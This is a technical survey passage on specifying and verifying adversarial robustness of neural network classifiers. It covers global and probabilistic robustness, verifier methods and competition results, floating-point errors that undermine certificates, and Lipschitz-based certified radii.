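For classification robustness, satisfaction is robust accuracy and security is empirical robust accuracy. A report that gives "robustness" as a percentage should state which of the three measures it used, because the same network can score near 0% on one measure and near 100% on another.

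### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

All four conditions concern one benign input x. The obvious way to cover every input is to require equal predictions for every close pair:

for all x and x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x') = f(x).

Suppose a classifier f meets this requirement on all CIFAR-10-sized images, with an L∞ radius of 8/255. Take any two images a and b, say a ship and a frog. No colour value differs by more than 1 between them, so one can fade from a to b in 32 equal steps, none of which changes any value by more than 8/255:

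a = x0, x1, x2, … , x32 = b.

Each image in this chain is close to the next, so f(x0) = f(x1) = ... = f(x32), and the ship and the frog get the same label. Because a and b were arbitrary, f is constant. Storing colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255 doesn't change this result, because each step can change a value by up to 8 levels.

A smaller ε only makes the chain longer. A proposition in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) implies that letting ε vary from input to input doesn't help either. If every input had a ball around it, however small, on which the label is constant, the inputs with each label would form an open set, meaning a set that contains a ball around each of its points. A box of inputs is connected, so it can't be divided into two or more non-empty open sets that don't overlap. The classifier would therefore give every input in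 the box the same label.

The argument counts every blended image as an input. If only real photographs count, the chain between classes may have a gap, because the classes may be far apart. This is why r-separation allows a classifier to be robust at every input that D can produce. But nobody can list those inputs, so a specification for all inputs usually covers a whole box and needs a weaker requirement.

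One option is to apply standard robustness to every pair. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define global robustness in this way, as a limit δ on the change in a chosen output between any two inputs at most ε apart. The chain now does no harm, since 32 small changes can add up to 32δ. The toy network from the first section,

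m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5,

meets this requirement with δ = 2ε under the L∞ norm. If the inputs change by a and b, the two sums change by a + b and a − b, and |a + b| + |a − b| is twice the larger of |a| and |b|. The label can still flip, because m is 0.02 at (0.26, 0) and −0.02 at (0.24, 0). Fukuda and colleagues have controllers in mind, such as adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should lead to similar acceleration. For such systems a bounded change is the actual goal. For a classifier it leaves open which labels change.

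### Letting the network abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the labels and give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, which means that it declines to answer. Their global robustness requires that

for all x and x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x') = f(x), or at least one of the two is ⊥.

A chain of inputs from a ship to a frog can now pass from "ship" to ⊥ (abstention) and from ⊥ to "frog" without violating the requirement. The classifier must abstain in a region between any two classes that is too wide to cross in one step of length ε.

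To build such a network, Leino and colleagues compute a bound K_i on how much the score of each class i can change per unit of change in the input. If class j has the highest score at x, the score for ⊥ is

the largest value of F_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) · ε over all other classes i.

Within a ball of radius ε around x, the score of the predicted class j can fall by at most K_j · ε, and the score of any other class i can rise by at most K_i · ε. If F_j(x) exceeds the score for ⊥, no other class can overtake j within the ball, so the original network is locally robust at x and the new network returns j. Otherwise, the new network returns ⊥.

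Applying this construction with radius ε/2 gives global robustness at ε. Suppose two inputs at most ε apart received the labels "ship" and "frog". Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. Local robustness at the two inputs would then require the original network to give the midpoint both labels, which is impossible.

In practice, a system under this requirement answers only when it has a certificate, which suits uses with a fallback for refused inputs, such as a human reviewer. A network that always abstains also meets the requirement, so the specification needs a minimum share of correct answers. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues' network gave a correct answer with a guarantee at an L2 radius of 1.58 for 63% of test digits. It abstained (⊥) or gave a wrong label for the other 37%.

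The guarantee also depends on correct values of K_i. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier programs for this check could certify outputs that were not robust, and that an adversary could exploit the errors. Those programs often used approximation methods that don't guarantee a valid bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

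### Requiring agreement only between confident predictions

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) weakens the global requirement by using confidence, the probability of the winning class, which many classifiers already report. In the asymmetric version, an input with confidence above a threshold τ must have the same label as every input within ε. In the symmetric version, two inputs within ε of each other must have the same label only if both have confidence above τ.

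Suppose τ is 80% and a small perturbation changes the prediction from dog with 95% confidence to cat with 60%. This violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. If the system sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a person, nobody will act on the cat label, and the symmetric version is enough. It is then equivalent to Leino and colleagues' requirement, with ⊥ as the answer whenever confidence is below τ. If the system also uses low-confidence predictions, only the asymmetric version protects against such changes.

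Athavale and colleagues compare the symmetric and asymmetric versions on a network with a single input x and scores x and 0. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above about 1.10 or below about −1.10. Confident inputs with different labels are at least about 2.20 apart, so the symmetric version, which compares only confident inputs, holds at ε = 1.5. The asymmetric version requires only one of the two inputs to be confident, and it fails at this radius because moving from 1.1 to −0.4 changes the label. In this example, the symmetric version holds up to twice the radius that the asymmetric version does.

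A network whose confidence never reaches τ trivially satisfies both versions, so they also need an accuracy requirement on confident answers. Both are hard for ordinary image classifiers to meet, because these classifiers assign over 90% confidence to vast numbers of images that look like noise.

Global requirements are harder to verify than local ones because both x and x' vary, so a verifier must analyze two runs of the network at once. According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier tools for the confidence-based requirement could handle only 15 ReLUs. Their own tool handles up to 500 ReLUs in one layer, or six layers of 50, and up to 561 input features. That is enough for some networks in real use, such as one that sorts particles at the CERN laboratory, but far from enough for a large image classifier. A local requirement on a named set of inputs remains the realistic choice for large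 classifiers.

### Replacing "for all" with a probability

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that "for all" is too strict when nobody is attacking, since violations that practically never occur may be acceptable. Probabilistic robustness replaces "for all" with a probability over random perturbations. Write ω for the distribution from which nature, or a tester, draws the perturbation v:

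probabilistic robustness at x = Pr[ h(x + v) = h(x) ], with v drawn from ω.

Some definitions use the true label c(x) instead of h(x), with the same consequences as before. In either case, the number is meaningless without ω. For example, "99% robust within 8/255" is incomplete because it omits the noise distribution and the norm, both of which are given in "99% under uniform noise in the L∞ ball of radius 8/255".

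Mangal and colleagues' own definition draws both inputs from the data distribution D. Among pairs that are at most a given distance apart, the Lipschitz condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is here the tolerated failure rate. This requires no noise model, but one must know D or substitute a standard distribution. The definition also suits photographs poorly, because two independently sampled photographs will almost never be within 8/255 of each other.

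Others set a tolerance κ for each input and count the inputs whose failure probability is at most κ. Mu and Lim object that κ is hard to justify and makes the result difficult to interpret. Changing κ can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose network A fails on 1% of perturbations around every input, while network B never fails around 99% of inputs and fails on every perturbation around the other 1%. Both have an average probabilistic robustness of 99%. With κ = 0.5%, A scores 0% and B scores 99%, but with κ = 2%, A scores 100% and B still scores 99%. A specification should therefore state whether it limits the average failure rate or the failure rate at each input.

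Mu and Lim also note that a finite sample cannot determine with certainty whether a failure probability is below κ. A tester who draws 1,000 perturbations around an input and sees no failure can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 0.3%, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

### Why noise rarely finds what an attacker finds

Casadio and colleagues found that random samples met standard robustness 100% of the time and strong classification robustness more than 98% of the time. They called these scores deceivingly high and didn't analyse them further. Verification had shown the ordinary Fashion-MNIST network to have standard robustness at only 0.5% of images.

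Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain the gap with geometry. Suppose the decision boundary is a flat surface at distance r from x, and a tester draws points uniformly from an L2 ball of radius R ≥ r around x. In n dimensions, the probability that a point lands on the other side is at most

½ · (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

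The smallest attack moves the input a distance r directly toward the decision boundary, but in many dimensions almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to that boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, random noise of length 2r crosses the boundary with probability at most about 10^−192.

Sutton and colleagues then measured the effect on real data. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes and looked for a small adversarial perturbation of each image. Around every image where they found one, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls 2, 5 and 10 times as large. The table gives median results on test images for a selection of class pairs.

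| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images vulnerable to the attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% |
| Of these, misclassified at least once with noise of 2 times the radius | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| With noise of 5 times the radius | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| With noise of 10 times the radius | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

Even 2,000 attempts per image with noise twice the attack's size would have missed nearly all the vulnerable images. On ImageNet, where images have about 150,000 dimensions, the attack worked on 94.2% of images for one standard network, and noise ten times as large changed the prediction on only 2.5% of those.

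The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. For CIFAR-10 and noise of ten times the radius, it predicts at most a 0.02% chance that 2,000 draws will find a failure, but the measured figure was 40.57%. Real boundaries curve, and the attack searched along a single direction, so the nearest boundary was probably closer than the attack's result indicated. Random testing therefore finds failures more often than the formula predicts, but it is still a very poor way to look for adversarial examples.

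### When nobody knows the noise

The distribution ω is often unknown. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose choosing a set P of plausible distributions, all confined to the ball, and reporting the lowest probabilistic robustness that any of them gives. The choice of P determines how strict this requirement is. The reported value is never below worst-case robustness, because an input that is robust throughout the ball scores 100% under every distribution. It equals worst-case robustness if P includes distributions that always produce one fixed perturbation, chosen separately for each input.

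To estimate the minimum, Wang and colleagues trained a flexible noise model, a mixture of several bell curves, to cause as many errors as possible. The percentages below are for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and count only images it classifies correctly without noise.

| L∞ radius | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 96.77% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 90.98% | 6.33% |
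| 16/255 | 97.26% | 76.27% | 0.05% |

The measure is conservative by definition, as Wang and colleagues say, but its estimate can be too high because training can miss the worst distribution. In their results at 16/255, the learned noise in the table, which could depend on both the image and its label, gave a score of 76.27%. A simpler noise model that could depend only on the label reduced the score to 64.88%. The more flexible noise should have reduced it at least as much, so 76.27% was not the minimum.

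When the likely disturbances are known, testing them directly is more informative. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested two standard networks on PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images in nine classes, with disturbances such as blur and changes in brightness. The smaller network classified 90.68% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% under poor focus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but scored about the same under motion blur, at 40.74%.

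These figures are far below the 97% or more that Wang and colleagues measured under uniform noise, so a probabilistic requirement is not always lenient. It suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise or a shaking microscope, when someone has measured how often and how severely they occur. An attacker can submit a perturbation that random noise would almost never produce, so a probabilistic requirement is unsuitable for a system whose inputs come from an adversary. A medical scanner that also accepts files from outside the hospital may need both a probabilistic and a worst-case requirement, each with its own perturbation set.

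## Proving the property at a fixed radius

Checking perturbed inputs one at a time can't prove a worst-case requirement. A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole perturbation set at once. Its user supplies a network, a benign input, a perturbation set and an output condition, and the verifier returns one of these results:

- "Holds" means that it has found an argument covering every x' in the set.
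- "Counterexample" means that it has found an allowed x' that violates the condition, which it also outputs.
- "Unknown" means that it has found neither, often because it ran out of time or memory.

A verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only for true properties. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it can determine whether each property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. But users can't easily check that a verifier is sound, because a "holds" result, unlike a counterexample, usually comes with no evidence to inspect. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual contest between verifiers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest.

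### Turning the property into a query

Verifiers search for a violation of the property. For the toy network from the first section, at the benign input x = (1, 0) with an L∞ radius of 0.5, the query is

find x1 in [0.5, 1.5] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5] such that m(x1, x2) ≤ 0.

The network predicts B wherever m is zero or negative, so any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists is a proof of local robustness. With more than two classes, the query becomes

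find x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε such that F_j(x') ≥ F_y(x') for some class j other than y.

For local robustness, y is the network's own prediction at x, and for classification robustness it is the true label. The competition's files also describe violations, so "unsat" (no solution) means that the property holds, and "sat" means that the tool has found a counterexample.

### Bounding the small network with intervals

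The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every number inside the network, one layer at a time. Write a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 for the inputs of the two ReLUs, so that

m = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − 0.5.

At ε = 0.5, x1 lies in [0.5, 1.5] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two lower ends, and then the two upper ends, puts a in [0, 2], and the same reasoning puts b in [0, 2]. The ReLUs leave these intervals unchanged, so m lies in [−0.5, 3.5]. The lower bound is negative, so the method can't rule out class B and returns "unknown".

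For a general ε, both a and b lie in [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε]. As long as 1 − 2ε is not negative, the lower bound on m is

2(1 − 2ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 4ε,

which is positive only for ε below 0.375.

The true radius is twice as large. A ReLU never returns less than its input, so

m ≥ a + b − 0.5 = 2x1 − 0.5 ≥ 2(1 − ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 2ε.

The point (1 − ε, 0) attains this bound for every ε up to 1, so 1.5 − 2ε is the exact minimum. At ε = 0.5 the minimum is 0.5, so the property holds. It holds for every ε below 0.75 and fails at 0.75, where the point (0.25, 0) has m = 0 and gets class B.

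Interval arithmetic certifies only half the radius because it does not track that a and b depend on the same inputs. At ε = 0.5, a reaches 0 only when x2 = −0.5, and b reaches 0 only when x2 = 0.5. The interval calculation combines these two minima, although no single input produces both. In deep networks, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### Keeping the inputs in the formula

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by bounding each neuron with a linear formula in the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. In the toy network, x2 then cancels when the formulas for a and b are added.

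The ReLU itself needs an approximation whenever its input z can have either sign. If z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z is never negative, ReLU(z) = z and no approximation is necessary. This is the case at ε = 0.5, so the method gets m = 2x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0.5 and proves the property that intervals left open.

At ε = 0.7, both a and b lie in [−0.4, 2.4], and the lower bound on m depends on the slope α. With α = 0 the bound is −0.5, which is too low to prove the property. With α = 1 it is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, which proves it. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the last two competitions, adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound it can. On this network, α = 1 proves the property up to the true radius of 0.75.

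### Splitting the problem into cases

Linear relaxation can still fail on a true property. Suppose the requirement at ε = 0.7 is standard robustness with δ = 1.5. Since m(1, 0) = 1.5, m must stay between 0 and 3 throughout the ball. The lower limit holds by the calculation above. For the upper limit, the relaxation gives

m ≤ (2.4/2.8) × (a + 0.4 + b + 0.4) − 0.5 = (6/7) × (2x1 + 0.8) − 0.5 ≤ 3.1,

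which is just too high. The verifier can then split the problem according to the signs of a and b:

- If a is negative, ReLU(a) = 0 and ReLU(b) is at most 2.4, so m ≤ 1.9.
- If b is negative and a is not, m ≤ 1.9 in the same way.
- If neither is negative, m = 2x1 − 0.5 ≤ 2.9.

Every case stays below 3, so the requirement holds. In this method, called branch-and-bound, the verifier bounds each case, discards those it has settled, and splits the rest again.

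A verifier can also split the input region. At ε = 0.5, cutting the range of x2 into four equal strips raises the interval method's lower bound on m from −0.5 to 0.25 in every strip, which completes the proof. Two strips raise the bound only to 0, and the proof needs a positive bound. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. For images with thousands of pixels, verifiers usually split on the signs of neurons instead.

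Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe this combination of layer-by-layer bounds and branch-and-bound as the approach of most leading verifiers. For ReLU networks it is complete in principle, because once the verifier fixes the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is linear and the query is easy to solve. But each split can double the number of cases, so 100 undecided neurons can produce up to 2^100 cases. In practice, a verifier needs bounds tight enough to discard most cases early.

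### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi build on this result by proving that the special case of finding a counterexample in a ball is also NP-complete, under every Lp norm. A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves all cases of such a problem in time that grows polynomially with their size. Proving local robustness is the complementary problem of showing that the ball contains no counterexample. It is coNP-complete, so the same limit applies.

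The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Suppose the formula requires "A or B or not C", and the network receives each variable as 0 or 1. Then ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 if this requirement fails and 0 otherwise. Adding up one such ReLU per requirement counts the failures, and further ReLUs can penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1. If a verifier shows that the count never reaches zero, it has proved that no assignment satisfies the formula.

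Training a robust network is harder still in this worst-case sense. The questions have different logical forms:

attack: is there an x' in the ball with f(x') ≠ f(x)?

robust training: are there parameters θ such that every x' in the ball has f_θ(x') = f_θ(x)?

Marro and Lombardi prove that the training question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single input x. Researchers widely believe that the class Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP, meaning that its hardest problems would remain difficult even for someone who could solve NP problems instantly. They suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences.

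This explanation is suggestive at most. If every parameter can be chosen freely, the training problem is trivial, because a constant classifier is robust everywhere. The problem becomes hard because the theorem restricts which parameter settings count as valid. The networks in the proof also encode logical formulas, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. Marro and Lombardi note that the asymmetry applies to defences built in during training. It reverses for a system that runs an exact attack on each input it receives, because running this defence is NP-hard, while defeating it with perturbations beyond its intended radius is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

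Verifiers can still solve many cases of useful size despite worst-case hardness. One set of problems in the 2026 competition consisted of 100 networks built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all.

### What verifiers can handle

Each problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. Nearly a third of the instances concerned very small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108 instances solved.

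The results of α,β-CROWN varied greatly between tasks. The table gives a selection, with network sizes in parameters.

| Task | Network size | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
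| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The ImageNet network is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its properties let the adversary change only one pixel, while the transformer properties let every colour value change by up to 1/255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The shares don't estimate success on ordinary inputs, because the designers of several tasks removed instances that a basic method could already prove.

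SuperSimple, a baseline in the same competition, gives an idea of how much branch-and-bound contributes. It runs a gradient attack and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It solved 46% of all instances, but on the collision-avoidance networks it proved only 54 of the 139 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

Ladner and colleagues report results on whole test sets for six image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier, allowing α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the better of two networks had a certified robust accuracy of 35.49% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.19%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which comes with no proof, correctly classified 73.71% of images under attack at the same radius. An engineer who needs proofs at 8/255 currently has to accept a far less accurate classifier.

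Unsolved cases can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At the smaller radius of 2/255, one network had a certified robust accuracy of 66.04%, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of images, so its robust accuracy could be from 66.04% to 72.62%. A wider version had a certified robust accuracy of 60.28%, but 14.33% of images were unsolved, so its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. A report of certified robust accuracy should state the time limit and the share of unsolved inputs.

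### When verifiers disagree

The organisers usually don't know whether the property holds for a given instance. If one tool returns "holds" and another returns a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample and accept it only if it violates the property. A tool earns full points for a "holds" result that no other tool refutes. On the small transformer task, the tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200 instances and won, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's results may all be right, but the task's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples and warned that the task might not expose unsound verifiers. The organisers penalised ACT for ten results on other tasks.

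Eight of the thirteen tools in the main track received penalties, ranging from one penalised result for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, whose developer blamed a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure unsoundness directly. Some tasks are better suited to measuring it, including one with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, and the logical-formula networks, which have known answers.

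A tool can also score well without being sound. SobolBox samples and optimises over the input region, and it can return "holds" when none of the outputs it found violates the property. Its developer calls such results unsound. It still gave the accepted answer on all 32 instances of a task with two-input networks.

Some disagreements come from rounding. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, violating the property on one machine but not another. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. The looser rule raised the number of penalised SobolBox results from 55 to 437, because counterexamples that had narrowly failed now counted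 as refuting its proofs.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the perturbation set. If its output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, it still earns full points but can't be used to refute another tool's result that the property holds, so two tools can both earn points for contradictory results.

### Exact proofs and rounded networks

The calculations for the toy network used exact arithmetic. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and it rounds after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. Suppose part of a network computes

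(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0.5 and 1.5. In exact arithmetic the result is x, which is always positive. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to 100,000,000 and the result is 0. A verifier that works with formulas cancels the two constants and correctly proves that the exact result is positive, but the proof is false for the deployed network. Rounding the verifier's own bounds outwards doesn't help if it has already cancelled the constants.

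*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* turned floating-point error into a practical attack in 2020, with efficient methods for finding inputs that contradict the proofs of two verifiers.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a more cautious certifier, the one whose code Tobler and colleagues proved correct. This certifier computes with exact fractions and usually underestimates how robust a network is, so its safety margin might have covered the rounding errors. Murray first looked for any counterexample at all, by moving from a test image across the decision boundary and then narrowing in on the boundary. The search found 30 counterexamples for each of three 32-bit networks, but at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in practice.

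Murray then tested ordinary images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the radii the networks were designed for, between 0.141 and 0.3. A gradient attack searched around every certified image for another valid 8-bit image with a different prediction and found none. For these networks, the rounding errors were small compared with the margins.

The result changed when Murray let an adversary choose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The attack found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates.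 Similar changes led to 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images). The attack can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

These experiments suggest that rounding is a minor risk when users train their own networks in the ordinary way and use a customary radius, but a serious risk when a network comes from an untrusted supplier. The supplier could tamper with the network in a way that users could not detect from its high accuracy or from a proof by a verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic.

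Murray also offers a repair that bounds how far the floating-point scores can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the ball, and requires the winning score to lead by that much more. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the attack had refuted. The extra requirement reduced certified robust accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where more precise measurements of the network recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the underlying theory by computer, but not the program that applies it.

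Tool developers have only partly responded. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, claim floating-point soundness only when the tool runs on a CPU, but they entered it on a machine with a GPU.

Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. In its best configuration, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 correctly, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 correctly but gave wrong answers on another 121. For larger networks, a specification that relies on a proof should at least name the deployed system's number format, software and hardware, and state whether the proof accounts for their rounding.

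## Computing a radius within which the prediction cannot change

A verifier tests one ε that its user chose in advance. Other programs take only a network and an input, and compute a radius within which the prediction cannot change. This radius, called a certificate, is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with another label. A certificate of 0.3 guarantees that the prediction stays the same for every ε up to 0.3, but doesn't show whether it can change at larger ε.

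A complete verifier can also produce certificates by bisection. On the toy network at (1, 0), the property holds at an L∞ radius of 0.5 and fails at 1. The user then tests the midpoint, 0.75, where the property fails, then 0.625, where it holds, and keeps halving the interval. Ten of these verifier calls locate the true radius of 0.75 to within 0.0005. On an image classifier, though, each call might take 1,000 seconds, the limit in the 2026 competition's whole-test-set runs, so ten calls could take almost three hours for one image.

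### Dividing the score margin by a Lipschitz constant

Knowing a Lipschitz constant L that holds for every pair of inputs gives a certificate that takes much less computation. The scores for two inputs never differ by more than L times the L2 distance between those inputs.

If the network predicts class y at x, its margin M(x) is the score F_y(x) minus the highest other score. An adversary must reduce this margin to zero to change the prediction.

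Say that a perturbation changes F_y by a and the score of a rival class by b, so that the gap between them changes by a − b. The Lipschitz bound limits the two changes jointly, since √(a² + b²) can be at most L · ‖x' − x‖. The gap shrinks fastest when F_y falls and the rival rises by equal amounts, each L · ‖x' − x‖ / √2. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖x' − x‖, and no rival can overtake y as long as

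‖x' − x‖ < M(x) / (√2 · L).

If the top two scores are 4.0 and 2.6 and L = 1, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. If we knew only that each score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the gap could shrink by 2 per unit, and the radius would be 0.70. In Brau and colleagues' general version, the factor √2 becomes 2 if the L∞ norm measures both inputs and scores, and 1 if the L1 norm does.

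Without L, a large margin does not show that the prediction is robust, because multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the margin by 10 without moving the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56. The margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. At the same image, a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24.

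### How loose constants shrink the radius

The toy network has a single score difference, m, so its certificate is the size of m divided by a bound on how fast m can change. Under the L∞ norm, the smallest valid bound is 2, since a perturbation of size ε changes m by at most 2ε. At (1, 0), where m = 1.5, the certificate is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which equals the true radius.

The smallest Lipschitz constant of a deep network is usually infeasible to compute, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives a simple substitute. In the toy network, a perturbation of size ε can change x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 by up to 2ε, so the first layer has constant 2. The ReLUs have constant 1. The last layer adds two numbers, so its constant is also 2. The product is 4, and the certificate drops to 1.5/4 = 0.375. Like interval bounds, which stopped at the same radius, the product ignores that both sums depend on the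 same inputs. This overestimate compounds with depth. If the product overstates the stretching by 20% at each of 50 layers, the certificate shrinks by a factor of about 9,100.

Even the smallest valid constant can give a loose certificate, because it must also hold where m changes fastest. At (−1, 0), the toy network has m = −0.5, so the certificate is 0.25, but the true radius is 0.75. Both ReLUs return zero at this point, and m does not change until the adversary has moved both coordinates by 0.5.

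### Building a network with a known constant

Designers avoid most of this looseness by choosing layers whose constants they control. Under the L2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLUs and most other nonlinear functions have constant 1. If every linear layer also has constant 1, the whole network has L = 1. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, because this keeps the layer-by-layer product close to the network's real constant.

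Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by where they impose the constraint:

- **In the training objective.** A penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² is zero only when the weight matrix W is orthogonal. Training trades this penalty off against accuracy, so W ends up close to orthogonal but without a strict bound.
- **In the layer.** Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ) converts it to an orthogonal matrix. For a 2 × 2 layer, θ − θᵀ contains one free number t, and W is a rotation by the angle t. Whatever value training picks for t, the layer stretches nothing.
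- **In the optimiser.** Training starts from orthogonal matrices, and every update moves along the surface that they form.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) constrain the optimiser and scale the method to networks with up to 2 billion parameters. They also had to replace convolutions, the small sliding filters that most image networks use. They prove that such a filter, applied to a single channel with wrap-around edges, preserves distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels horizontally or vertically between orthogonal layers.

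Transformers are harder to certify because their attention layers multiply the input by itself, and the slope of such a product, like that of x², grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A known constant doesn't by itself make the certificates large. A network with L = 1 can have margins near zero if training ignores them, so designers add a term such as

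max(0, √2 · L · ε − M(x, y)),

where M(x, y) is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. At the customary L2 radius of 36/255 and L = 1, the required margin is 0.2. A training image with a margin of 0.15 incurs a penalty of 0.05, and one with a margin above 0.2 incurs none.

The certificate is valid only if L is not an underestimate. The power method, a common way to compute the largest singular value, approaches it from below. For a layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, two steps from the starting vector (1, 1) give about 1.84 instead of 2, and dividing by 1.84 makes the certified radius 8% too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues also point out that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is really 1 depends on rounding throughout training.

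### Taking a vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without requiring the network's Lipschitz constant. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to choose when independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input x. In practice, one estimates this class by running f on many noisy copies of x and taking the most common answer.

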